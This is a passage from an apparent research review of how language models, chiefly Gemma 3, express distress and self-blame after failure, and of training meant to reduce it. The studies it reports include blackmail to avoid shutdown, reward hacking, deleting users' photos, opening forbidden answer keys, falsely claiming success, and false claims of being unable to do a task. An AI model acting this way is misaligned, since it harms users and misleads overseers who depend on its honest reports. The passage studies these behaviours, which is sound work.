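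Steering was meant to settle whether desperation causes misbehaviour, but it did not reproduce the effect. Steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 points, and steering it in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. The steering was slight, so the researchers regard this as only weak evidence that desperation plays no causal part. Gemma may also be a poor model to test. Jhaveri and colleagues cite Berg and Kaiser (2026), who found that Gemma was one of two models out of seven whose choices did not reliably follow positive or negative patterns in their internal activity.

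In the only direct check on ordinary performance, Gemma was no worse after rejection at noticing and repairing a wrong step in a piece of arithmetic. This task was unlike the ones on which it had been rejected, so the result bears on whether the effects spread widely but provides little evidence about a further attempt at the same puzzle.

### Steering towards distress

Stronger steering has produced much larger changes in other models. Jhaveri and colleagues describe two results from *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a model learns that it faces shutdown and could prevent this by blackmailing someone. Steering it towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent. Steering towards desperation also raised the rate of *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the scoring system without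 doing the task properly, from 5 to 70 percent. The steering gave the model no new goal or facts about its situation, so Jhaveri and colleagues argue that goals alone cannot explain why a model behaves badly.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a pattern closer to the expectations that matter in attribution theory. In *How's It Going?*, they trained models to get through a maze described in emotionally neutral terms. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, the training drew on an existing direction in the models that seems to represent how well things are going relative to their goals. Steering along it changed the models' tone, their confidence, how often they backtracked and how often they refused harmless requests, all together. A failure could plausibly affect the next attempt through confidence and backtracking. But a model may represent that it is failing without deciding why, and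 Jhaveri and colleagues point out that this representation alone is not enough to predict whether the model will cheat, give up or do something else.

Among the steering studies, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) contains the most self-condemning text. The study extracted a direction for pain from 25 models, using sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The comparison sentences described fear, anger, bad events, painless sensations and neutral facts.

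They then steered each model while it completed prompts consisting of a bland statement, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, followed by "I feel:". Weak steering produced vague discomfort. Somewhat stronger steering produced text such as "I am a failure, a loser, a waste of space", and the strongest produced repetition or nonsense. The sequence was much the same in all 25 models, including those with no training as assistants. The prompts described no failure, so "I am a failure" did not explain an event and would not count as an attribution under the coding rules adapted from CAVE. The result shows that steering can produce the language of characterological self-blame without a failure to prompt it.

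Tagliabue and colleagues also tested how the same direction affects models' choices. They first trained three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they could feel pain, because otherwise the larger ones rarely engaged with the task. Each model then chose one of two buttons to press. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
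|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not press a switch that does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Give a low-effort answer, not a thorough one | 3% | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| End the conversation, not continue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

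Steering with the pain direction made destructive choices common but had little effect on giving up. The steered model rarely ended the conversation. It chose low effort more often than the unsteered model, but fear and random directions had a similar effect. Its factual accuracy was nearly the same, with 138 of 200 answers correct under steering and 137 without it. In the version with 72 billion parameters, however, the score on simple two-option questions fell from 100 to 76.5 percent.

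When asked which button would be better to press, and separately which would be worse, the steered 32-billion-parameter model named the harmful button both times on 52 percent of prompts. Steering seems to have drawn it towards the harmful option whatever the question, so its destructive choices may not be preferences.

Repeated rejection of a model's work was among the situations that activated the pain direction most strongly. But without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 cases where a user insulted it, dismissed it or misled it about its own behaviour. Deleting someone's photos is an extreme act, so the test could have missed a milder effect.

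These studies make the third route plausible, because steering a model along a single internal direction can produce self-condemning words in one test and harmful actions in another. But in unsteered models, the best evidence for this route is a modest link between Gemma's probe readings and its use of the answer key, which Jhaveri and colleagues tried and failed to confirm by steering.

### "Learned incapacity"

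In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) examined a single 86-turn conversation in which the model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly declined to analyse its own provider, with phrases such as "this functionality is not available". Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, and proposes that training which penalises certain topics could produce it.

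The analogy is weak on the point that matters most for self-blame, because the model refused according to the topic of the question, not after a series of failures. In the original experiments, nothing the animal did could stop the shock, whereas a model in training can usually earn a better score by refusing. If training caused these refusals, the model learned a response that worked rather than learning that no response would. Lee uses the term as a description and makes no claim about the cause, which one conversation could not establish.

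The case illustrates how a researcher can check a model's statement that it cannot do a task, by giving it the same task with a different subject. If the model then succeeds, the statement was false, whatever produced it.

### The missing experiment

To test directly whether self-blame changes later performance, researchers would choose tasks that a model completes about half the time on a second attempt, so that its success rate could rise or fall. They would record a real failed first attempt at each task, end the transcript just after the error message, and use the same transcript in every arm of the experiment. The arms would differ only in one inserted sentence.

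That sentence must not give away the solution. "I edited the wrong configuration file" is internal, unstable and specific, but it also tells the model what to fix. If it led to better results than "I am not capable of this", the extra information could be the reason. A template avoids the problem. "That failed because I was briefly unreliable with this file" has three parts that researchers can change separately:

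- "I was" can become "the tools were", which makes the cause external.
- "Briefly" can become "always", with the verb in the present tense, which makes it stable.
- "This file" can become "everything", which makes it global.

The eight combinations cover every type of explanation, from the mild original to "I am always unreliable with everything". A ninth arm would insert a neutral remark of similar length, such as "That run has finished and its output is in the log", and a tenth would insert nothing. An eleventh could remove the failed attempt. The difference between the tenth and eleventh arms would measure the effect of the failure itself, and comparing an explanation with the neutral remark would measure what the explanation adds.

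Template sentences may not sound like the model. In a second version, researchers could let the model continue each failed transcript many times, collect the explanations it writes, have raters score them, and assign them at random to new runs. They would have less control over the wording, but the sentences would be ones the model actually produces. Moving the same sentence from the model's own turn to a saved note or the user's message would also help, since a model may treat "you are always unreliable" as an order to be careful.

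Before the next attempt, researchers should ask the model for its chance of success in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the attempt. In the reformulated theory, an attribution does harm by changing expectations, so if the estimate does not change, the model has probably not accepted the explanation. If the model's internal activity is accessible, researchers could also use probes at the same point to check whether the sentence changes the patterns linked to frustration or desperation. If it changes behaviour only when it also changes those patterns, the second and third routes may be parts of one process.

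Accuracy should not be the only outcome:

| Outcome | Measurement | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hidden tests passed on the next attempt | This is what users care about most |
| Persistence | Number of further attempts before stopping, on solvable and unsolvable tasks | Stopping is a mistake on the first kind and correct on the second |
| Changed strategy | Whether the next attempt uses a different method, judged by raters who can't see the inserted sentence | In people, blaming the method led to more changes of strategy |
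| Rule-breaking | Opening a forbidden answer key or editing the tests | Rejected models may carry on by illegitimate means |

The later task should also vary, as it would in a fair test on people. The theory predicts that self-blame using "always" will hurt performance on the same kind of task more than self-blame using "briefly", and that "everything" will hurt performance on an unrelated task more than "this file". Either prediction could fail even if the other holds.

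The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the success rate is *p*₁ = 50 percent after the neutral remark and *p*₂ = 45 percent after a pessimistic attribution. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

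The sum in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2475, the denominator is 0.0025, and *n* is about 1,560. Detecting a drop to 40 percent would require only about 385 runs per arm, while detecting a drop to 48 percent would require about 9,800. An experiment with a hundred runs per arm would probably miss an effect of the size a single sentence seems likely to have.

Some arms need fewer than 1,560 runs. Each dimension's effect is measured by comparing four of the eight explanations with the other four, so about 390 runs of each would be enough to detect an average difference of 5 points. But this design could miss an effect that occurred only with the full combination, because a 5-point drop in one of the eight arms would appear as an average difference of 1.25 points on each dimension. It would be safer to give the pessimistic, neutral and no-explanation arms 1,560 runs each and the other seven explanations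 about 390 each, for a total of roughly 7,400. The arm without the failed attempt would add another 1,560.

The formula is also valid only if runs are independent. Ten runs from the same failed transcript tend to succeed or fail together because they share a task and an error. If different arms used different transcripts and the correlation between such runs were 0.1, the required number of runs would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to nearly 3,000 per arm. Using every transcript in every arm avoids most of this increase, because easy and hard tasks then affect all arms equally. Researchers would still need many different transcripts, since an explanation might lower performance on some tasks but not others.

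With 1,560 independent runs per arm, the 95 percent interval around the difference would extend about 3.5 points in each direction. A result near zero would therefore rule out a drop of 5 points or more on those tasks, but it would not show whether the sentence makes a model quit sooner or try to use the answer key.

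## Training that changes how models respond to failure

Training changes a model so that it responds differently to the same failure, whereas a test of whether self-blame matters would keep the model fixed and change one sentence in its context. Most work on such training concerns Gemma 3 27B, because few other models react to rejection strongly enough for training to reduce the reaction much. The experimenters trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They measured frustration, rule-breaking and error correction, but nobody rated the causes Gemma gave for its failures before and after training, so any effect on explanatory style is an inference.

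### Reassuring prompts

Instructing a model takes less work than training it. Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and did not take tricky puzzles personally, and they ended each rejection with a supportive remark. In three-turn conversations, the mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of responses still scored 5 or more. Some of the remarks also changed the task. In one, they told Gemma that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were both "wins", so a response that would have been a failure now counted as a success.

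Examples of calm behaviour did worse. When Jhaveri and colleagues filled Gemma's context with 32 calm replies to complaints about failure, it produced negative language. These results and Shah's unsuccessful attempts to rewrite Gemma's earlier replies gave researchers a reason to change the weights.

### Imitating calm answers

*Supervised finetuning* continues a model's training on example conversations, adjusting its weights to make the example responses more probable. Soligo and colleagues collected the responses that stayed calm on every turn under the reassuring prompts, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and trained Gemma on 650 of these responses mixed with 500 ordinary examples. Frustration did not fall, even on the kind of puzzle used in training.

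For a second set of examples, Gemma played a teacher who enjoys explaining why some puzzles can't be solved. The instructions told Gemma to respond to an unsolvable puzzle by enthusiastically explaining its conflicting constraints, not by apologizing, which amounts to teaching an external attribution. Training on these examples slightly increased frustration. In its most distressed response to a puzzle, the trained model wrote of "my complete and utter failure" and begged the user to save it.

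Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer answers were part of the problem. In conversations with insulting, disappointed or sarcastic users, Gemma's average response grew from 447 words to 836 after training on the first set and to 1,074 after training on the second. Since the judge scored only the most negative quotation, a longer response had more chances to score highly.

### Choosing between calm and frustrated answers

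*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *c* and a rejected response *r*, it minimises

*L* = −log σ(β [log(π(*c* | *x*) / π₀(*c* | *x*)) − log(π(*r* | *x*) / π₀(*r* | *x*))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the original model acts as an anchor. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable than it was, or the rejected one less probable. Supervised finetuning on calm answers never shows the model a frustrated answer to move away from, which may be why DPO succeeded where it failed.

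Soligo and colleagues used 280 training pairs, all about number puzzles and all from the first three turns of a conversation. The share of high-frustration responses (scoring 5 or more) fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across the full set of conditions, which included factual questions and eight-turn conversations. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, a workshop version of the study, reports a fall from 24.7 to 0.6 percent. Training also removed most of the extreme outbursts, although 88 percent of the rejected responses in the training pairs were mild, scoring only 3 or 4.

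Gemma's scores did not fall on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding, but none of those tests measured whether it could find and correct its own mistakes.

The three pairs that Soligo and colleagues print differ in the causes they mention as well as in tone:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Which explanation is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Blames "a simple addition error" | Blames "a pattern of inefficient exploration" | The addition error is real, but the answer also used a number that the puzzle did not supply |
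| Starts to explain why a coin puzzle might be impossible | Says its reasoning process is flawed | The coin puzzle, as printed, has a solution: one quarter, three dimes and two pennies |
| Says it was over-eager and made an error | Suspects a fault in the question | The question is at fault, because no order of the permitted steps works |

The third column is a check of the printed puzzles, not part of the study. In the first two pairs, the preferred response gives a more specific or more external cause. In the third, training pushed Gemma away from the correct explanation because the response containing it also included "ARGH!!!!" and a row of exclamation marks. Three of the 280 pairs are too few to show the overall direction, but they show that selecting for calm is different from selecting for accuracy.

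The trained model's explanations for its failures are also mixed. After repeated rejection on a puzzle, it suggested that it had been "too focused on building *up* to 156" and should start from a larger number. This attributes the failure to a strategy it could change, the kind of explanation that helped people in the persuasion experiments. On an ordinary request, it cited "the limitations of my current knowledge" and its ability to recall information accurately, an explanation that is internal, probably stable and fairly global. Both quotations come from its most frustrated responses, so they may not be typical.

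### Expression and internal activity

Training could teach a model to avoid distressed words without changing whatever produces them. Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways.

They first trained adapters on only some of the model's layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. If training changed only the choice of words, adapters on the last layers should have been enough. But adapters on the final 20 layers did not reduce frustration effectively, while adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as adapters on every layer.

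To estimate which emotion words the middle layers favoured, they then translated the activity there into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. They averaged the scores of about 1,200 words for anger, sadness and other basic emotions, and compared the result with ordinary conversations. Both models read the same frustrated text. In one long conversation, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. In the trained model, neither the anger score nor the sadness score rose above 0.2. Across 12 frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and about 0.5 in the trained one. In the original model, these scores were already raised before it expressed any emotion.

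These checks are evidence against the idea that training changed only the final wording. The second is less conclusive because its measure relies on emotion words, and a model trained to avoid them might score lower even if some other internal sign of distress remained. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the text's sentiment is the only reference point.

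Training also had much less effect once a response had become distressed. When Soligo and colleagues had the trained model continue paraphrased extracts from extremely frustrated responses, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or more, which was lower than for the original instruct model and similar to the base model. Gemma 4 seems to recover better, since its frustration dropped after Dhoot and Shah planted frustrated replies in its history. However, Gemma 4 was tested at the start of a new turn, while Soligo and colleagues' model had to continue from the middle of an outburst.

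A more recent method could test whether the tendency has gone. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models in the opposite direction, using 450 examples of distressed replies to puzzles. They allowed only a fraction *p* of the adapter's weights to change, and compared the resulting distress score with the score when all of them could change:

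*R* = distress score at *p* / distress score with the whole adapter.

Gemma 3 27B reached roughly its full level of distress with 15 to 25 percent of the adapter, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B did not. Gemma also needed fewer weights to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or to keep mentioning birds. When a model learns a behaviour this easily, Kane and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model already has the behaviour. Nobody seems to have applied their method to the DPO-trained Gemma. If that model relearned distress as easily as the original learned it, DPO probably hid the tendency more than it removed it.

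### Training Gemma to answer as if nobody had objected

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without an addition that should make no difference. In Shah's experiment, the addition was a history of rejections. He took conversations in which Gemma had scored 5 or more, kept everything up to the frustrated response, and replaced that response with the answer Gemma gave to the question alone, or with a lightly rewritten version of that answer. This produced 1,868 pairs, each with a hostile context and a calm answer, which he mixed with an equal amount of ordinary instruction data.

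Cumulative frustration, the average score over 20 turns, fell by 86 percent. On the last turn, no response scored 5 or more. Gemma no longer deleted itself in the mathematics conversations, and it deleted itself in only 1.6 percent of the WildChat ones.

This training closely resembles supervised finetuning on calm answers, which had failed for Soligo and colleagues. The choice of contexts may explain the difference in results. Their calm examples came from conversations of at most three turns that had stayed calm throughout, so none showed a calm answer after a distressed history. Shah's examples came from the situations in which Gemma had broken down. Shah also used nearly three times as many examples.

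The target answers may have taught Gemma less about failure than the results suggest. Gemma wrote them without seeing any rejection, so they don't include explanations of failure. Training on such answers could remove self-blame by removing explanations altogether. After 13 rejections on the bat-and-ball problem, the trained model calmly recalculated that the ball costs five cents. This was the right response because the answer was correct, but it would have been a mistake if the answer had been wrong. Shah does not report how often the trained model revised answers that were wrong.

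*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment, including a control model trained on the same number of ordinary instructions but no calm responses to rejection.

| Measure | Original Gemma | Ordinary instructions | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frustration on turn 20, mathematics | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% |
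| High frustration on turn 20, WildChat | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| Self-deletion, mathematics | 47% | 9% | 0% |
| Self-deletion, WildChat | 42% | 18% | 2% |
| Resistance to misleading hints in multiple-choice questions | 65.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Agreement with users' stated opinions | 90.7% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Alignment score, facts about a notorious person before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
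| Alignment score, same facts after the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.6% | 74.8% | 77.5% |

The alignment scores run from 0 to 100 and come from a test of whether giving a model biographical facts about people such as Hitler leads it to adopt those people's views. Consistency training made Gemma more resistant when the facts came before the question and much less resistant when they came after it. Gautam and colleagues suggest that learning to stay calm under pressure turned into a general willingness to cooperate, including with apparent requests to role-play. Shah's earlier write-up of the same experiment conflicts with this account, because it reported no significant change when the facts came after the question.

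They also differ on harmful requests. Shah's account and the appendix to the later paper report that the share Gemma refused rose from 49 to 87 percent. The paper's main text gives the same numbers as the success rate of attacks, which would mean the trained model was far less safe. The numbers seem more likely to be refusal rates, because the detailed results table labels them that way, but the test is worth repeating before using the method.

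Such side effects are difficult to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, machine learning researchers read samples of training data and tried to predict a behaviour that the data would produce elsewhere. They were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The study searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data should be less likely to have them. But many of its datasets had only about 150 examples, which suggests that a few hundred calm responses could be enough to change other behaviour.

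Gautam and colleagues also tried matching Gemma's internal activity, instead of its answers, across the clean and rejected versions of a conversation. All three variants of this method raised average frustration on mathematics problems, from 4.50 to between 5.31 and 6.11. Gautam and colleagues argue that the clean prompt contains no earlier answers or rejections, so much of the activity in the longer conversation has no counterpart to match. Specifying what Gemma should write avoided this problem.

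### Calmness and error correction

Less frustration would be a poor bargain if the model also stopped noticing its mistakes. Jhaveri and colleagues tested for this with several kinds of training:

- *Narrated solutions.* Gemma learned from 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, retold in a calm or a neutral tone. Some versions added 1,500 episodes of self-review, in which it found and fixed a planted error.
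- *A joyful character.* They used Open Character Training, a procedure for giving a model a chosen personality.
- *Documents about failure.* They wrote 15,172 documents about an invented research field, "long-horizon attempt dynamics", which presented failed attempts as a normal part of long projects, concentrated near the start. Gemma learned from these as ordinary reading matter, not as examples of how to reply.

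The resulting models are hard to compare because a model that stays calm early in a conversation leaves calm text in its own context, which could make its later replies calmer without any deeper change. The *identical-history test* removes this difference. Jhaveri and colleagues took conversations in which the original Gemma had been rejected seven times, gave every model exactly the same text, including the original's distressed replies, and compared what each model did next. The test keeps the explanation in the context fixed and varies the model, which is roughly the reverse of the missing experiment on self-blame.

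The table shows how each trained model differed from the original. Differences are in percentage points, except for the frustration scores, which use the 0–10 scale.

| Training | Rise in frustration under rejection | Frustration on identical histories | Misbehaviour on identical histories | Extra misbehaviour caused by rejection | Altered steps repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −1.78 | −1.47 | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
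| Neutral narration with review | −1.20 | −0.68 | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm narration, no review | −1.18 | −0.77 | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −2.11 | −2.02 | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | Similar to joyful character | −1.19 | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

The original model misbehaved 64.7 percent of the time on these histories and had a frustration score of 4.63. All five trained models misbehaved less often and had lower frustration scores. Internal readings for frustration and desperation also fell in every case, so the training had changed more than the tone of the text the models left for themselves.

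Most of the improvement was not specific to rejection, because the trained models also misbehaved less after neutral replies. The fifth column shows the reduction in the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes, which was clear only for the joyful character and the documents. The original model misbehaved 15.5 points more often after rejections than after neutral replies. If the same baseline applies here, the gap fell to about 3 points for the joyful character and disappeared for the model trained on documents.

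Those were also the two kinds of training that damaged error correction. In the repair test, Gemma continued a worked solution after the researchers had made one of its steps wrong. The joyful model's repair rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than the original's. It also caught 24.5 percent of the errors planted in complete solutions, compared with 40.5 percent for the original. The loss was far larger for the model trained on documents.

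This second model seems to have become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, since it erred in both directions. It flagged 21 percent of *correct* solutions as needing repair, about twice the original's 10 percent, whereas a model that had become complacent about mistakes should have flagged fewer. It may have learned to expect errors in early attempts without learning how to find them.

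When training on narrated solutions included review practice, Gemma kept its ability to repair wrong steps with either calm or neutral narration, and the calm version slightly improved that ability. Calm narration without review practice reduced it. The two versions with review flagged 12 to 16 percent of correct solutions, so the practice did not make Gemma much more likely to flag good work. The training and the test both used planted errors in the same collection of mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the benefit would extend to a failed program, where the model has to work out for itself that something is wrong.

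The pooled misbehaviour rate also needs careful interpretation, because it counts quitting together with opening a forbidden answer key and falsely claiming success. A model taught that long projects begin with failures might quit less often, which isn't necessarily better behaviour when the puzzle is impossible.

### How much would any training have helped?

Several kinds of training unrelated to failure also reduced Gemma's distress. In the study by Gautam and colleagues, training on ordinary instructions nearly halved high frustration on mathematics. It also cut self-deletion by more than half on both mathematics and WildChat requests, although frustration on WildChat requests rose. In another of their experiments, consistency training on jailbreaks, with no frustrated conversations, lowered average frustration on mathematics from 4.50 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 after training aimed at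 frustration. Training on neutral narration of correct mathematics also had a sizeable effect.

DPO needs a similar control, which Soligo and colleagues did not run. *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, by ebt005, describes a placebo experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 9B. After the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it received a hostile message saying it was wrong. One adapter was trained to prefer the less distressed of two responses, and the placebo adapter was trained to prefer the shorter one. On new questions, distressed language fell by 65.8 percent with the first adapter and by 34.2 percent with the placebo. About half of the first adapter's reduction could therefore have come from training that did not target distress.

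Of the six outcomes, only distressed language changed more under the real treatment than under the placebo. Hostile feedback still affected the chosen answer's lead over the alternatives as much as before. This result, unlike the internal checks on Gemma 3, fits the worry that training can remove distressed language and leave other effects of criticism untouched. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small experiment in which distress was mild to begin with, averaging 1.4 out of 10. The treatment also fell short of the 80 percent reduction that the design had required in advance.

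These controls show that it is risky to attribute a fall in frustration to the content of the training data. Gemma 3's distress appears easy to disrupt, so training it on hopeful explanations of failure might produce an improvement that training on recipes or grammar exercises would also have produced.

### The closest test of attribution retraining

The documents about failure most closely resemble attributional retraining in psychology. Like the evidence on grades that Wilson and Linville gave students, they describe a general pattern and leave the reader to apply it. Both present the cause of an early failure as unstable, meaning that it should pass. Both also suggest that other people fail in the same way, which gives the individual less reason to conclude that the fault is personal.

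DPO and consistency training reward a type of reply, so a model could satisfy them by changing its manner without treating failure any differently. The documents contain no replies to imitate. If training on them changed how Gemma responds to rejection, a plausible reason is that Gemma drew on their content about failure.

Jhaveri and colleagues did not set out to test attributions. They did not code Gemma's explanations before and after training, so nobody knows whether it replaced "my reasoning process is flawed" with "early attempts often fail", some other cause, or no explanation at all. They also did not ask Gemma how likely it was to succeed next time, so they can't say whether its expectations changed. This matters because, according to the reformulated theory, expectations do the harm. Nor did they measure success at a later task that Gemma could do, the outcome that matters most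 in human trials.

The large drop in error repair could come from the documents' message about failure, or from training on thousands of documents about something other than mathematics. A control for the documents' content could help separate these explanations. The researchers prepared a matched set about another invented field, "valence studies", but report no comparison between the two sets on the rejection tests. They also trained each document model only once.

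A better version would code explanations on all three dimensions in both models, using failures with known causes. It would include the matched documents and add review practice to test whether the practice prevents the damage. It could also vary the message by comparing "early attempts fail", which only suggests waiting, with "early attempts fail because the first method is often wrong", which gives a reader something to change.

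### Other models and other aims

None of these methods for reducing distress has a published replication on a large model outside the Gemma family. The main obstacle is a lack of suitable models. Gautam and colleagues tested other kinds of consistency training on Llama and Qwen models but limited the frustration experiment to Gemma 3 27B, because only Gemma models reliably became frustrated. Gemini 2.5 showed similar behaviour, but outside researchers can't retrain it in the same way. The improvement between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would be the most useful case to study if Google disclosed what it had changed.

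Other researchers have focused on what a model should do when it is likely to fail, regardless of its tone. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results, encourages guessing. If only success earns a reward, an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success earns more reward on average than stopping safely, even when a wrong action could corrupt a database. Their method, GracefulRL, trains a model to choose a safe fallback when acting would be unreliable. Across a range of tasks and model sizes, the trained models largely kept their ability to solve problems and used the fallback selectively.

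A simple reward scheme, not necessarily the one they used, shows why a model should sometimes stop. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a safe fallback earns *b*. A model with a chance *p* of success should attempt the task only if *p* is greater than *b*. With *b* = 0.2, it should attempt a task that it would complete half the time and decline one that it would complete one time in ten. Stopping because "I can't do this reliably" therefore helps when that is true, but lowers the model's expected reward when it is false.

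This depends on the model having a reasonable estimate of *p*, and Barkan and colleagues found that models usually overestimate it. Training a model to fall back also doesn't teach it to explain why it failed, so it could stop at the right moment but blame the wrong cause. ReTAS addresses this second problem by rewarding a small model for naming the correct source of a failure as well as for the right answer, but its tests did not involve repeated rejection or measure self-blame.

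## Designing character training for accurate failure explanations

Before choosing a training method, developers have to decide what makes an explanation of failure good. The preference training that calmed Gemma selected for tone, in at least one case over accuracy. Developers use character training to instill lasting traits, but they can neglect accuracy there in the same way.

### What developers ask for

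Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says it cares about Claude's "psychological security", both for Claude's sake and because it may affect Claude's judgment and safety. Gemma's extra rule-breaking after rejection is consistent with such an effect but doesn't prove it.

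OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the October version, OpenAI (2025) instructs a model that makes a significant error to acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. It wants humility without "downplaying its own capabilities", and optimism that doesn't require "a cheerful spin on things". The examples are more informative than these principles, because several contrast different ways of reporting the same difficulty:

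| Situation | Response OpenAI prefers | Response OpenAI classes as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A user holds up a page with glare on it | Mentions the glare and asks the user to move the page or read it aloud | "I can't see what you're showing me." |
| A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle | Mentions the illegible label and asks for the name of the medicine | "I can't answer that." |
| A user sets a competition mathematics problem that the model fails to solve | Describes the approaches that failed and offers to try others | "This question is too hard for me." |

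In the first two cases, the preferred response identifies a specific obstacle and asks for something that would remove it. In the third, the preferred response gives no cause for the failure, and OpenAI still marks it as having minor issues because a correct solution would be better. "This question is too hard for me" may be true, but a model that has not tried the problem has little basis for saying so. The example doesn't cover a model with good evidence of a lasting inability.

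None of the passages above explains how a model should choose between "I misread the file", "the file was missing" and "I can't do this reliably". OpenAI may have addressed this since. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance for older models, so some of these examples may have changed. OpenAI acknowledged in the October version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it.

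### Open Character Training

Companies do not fully disclose how they train their models' character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training. They used it to train three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones.

They first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

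The second step was preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution with instructions to embody it and answered a set of prompts, some general and others designed to bring out a particular trait. The small model answered the same prompts without those instructions. Direct preference optimisation then treated the larger model's answers as preferred and the small model's as rejected.

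In the third step, the small model wrote its own training data. With the constitution in its instructions, it answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including requests for a Wikipedia-style biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then removed the constitution and trained the model to produce all 12,000 texts without it. They hoped this would teach details of the character that ten statements could not cover.

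To test whether the personas persisted, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them from a single response. They then gave the models 500 new prompts, each followed by an instruction to drop the act, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They used eight versions of this instruction. Models given only a prompt describing the persona often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Personas produced by steering persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The character-trained models were the easiest to recognise on average.

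Another test opened each conversation with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the third step, which trained the models on self-written texts, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so that step made the personas harder to displace.

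These are good tests of whether a style survives an instruction or one out-of-character answer. But they contain no failures, so they do not show whether a trained way of explaining failure would survive several rejections in a row.

The remorseful persona shows that the procedure can also create self-doubt. Maiya and colleagues designed it to be timid, over-apologetic and dismissive of its own skills. Asked which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, the original Llama named five and gave reasons for each. The remorseful version called itself "really quite unqualified" to decide, named five people without explaining any particular choice, and apologised repeatedly, although it had not failed at anything. Developers can evidently train characterological self-doubt into a model, which makes it more plausible that some have done so by accident.

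Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models preferred before training. They offered a model two traits at a time from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge model infer the choice from the response. When told to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, Gemma 3 4B favoured "anxious" above all others. This fits the distress that other researchers found in larger Gemma 3 models, although choosing to act anxious differs from becoming distressed after a failure.

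The procedure's inventors intended it to change manner more than content, which is a weakness when the goal is to teach accurate explanations. In their opening example, several personas decline to help a user buy steroids, each in its own style. When a model explains a failure, content matters most, because an explanation that names the wrong file is wrong in any style.

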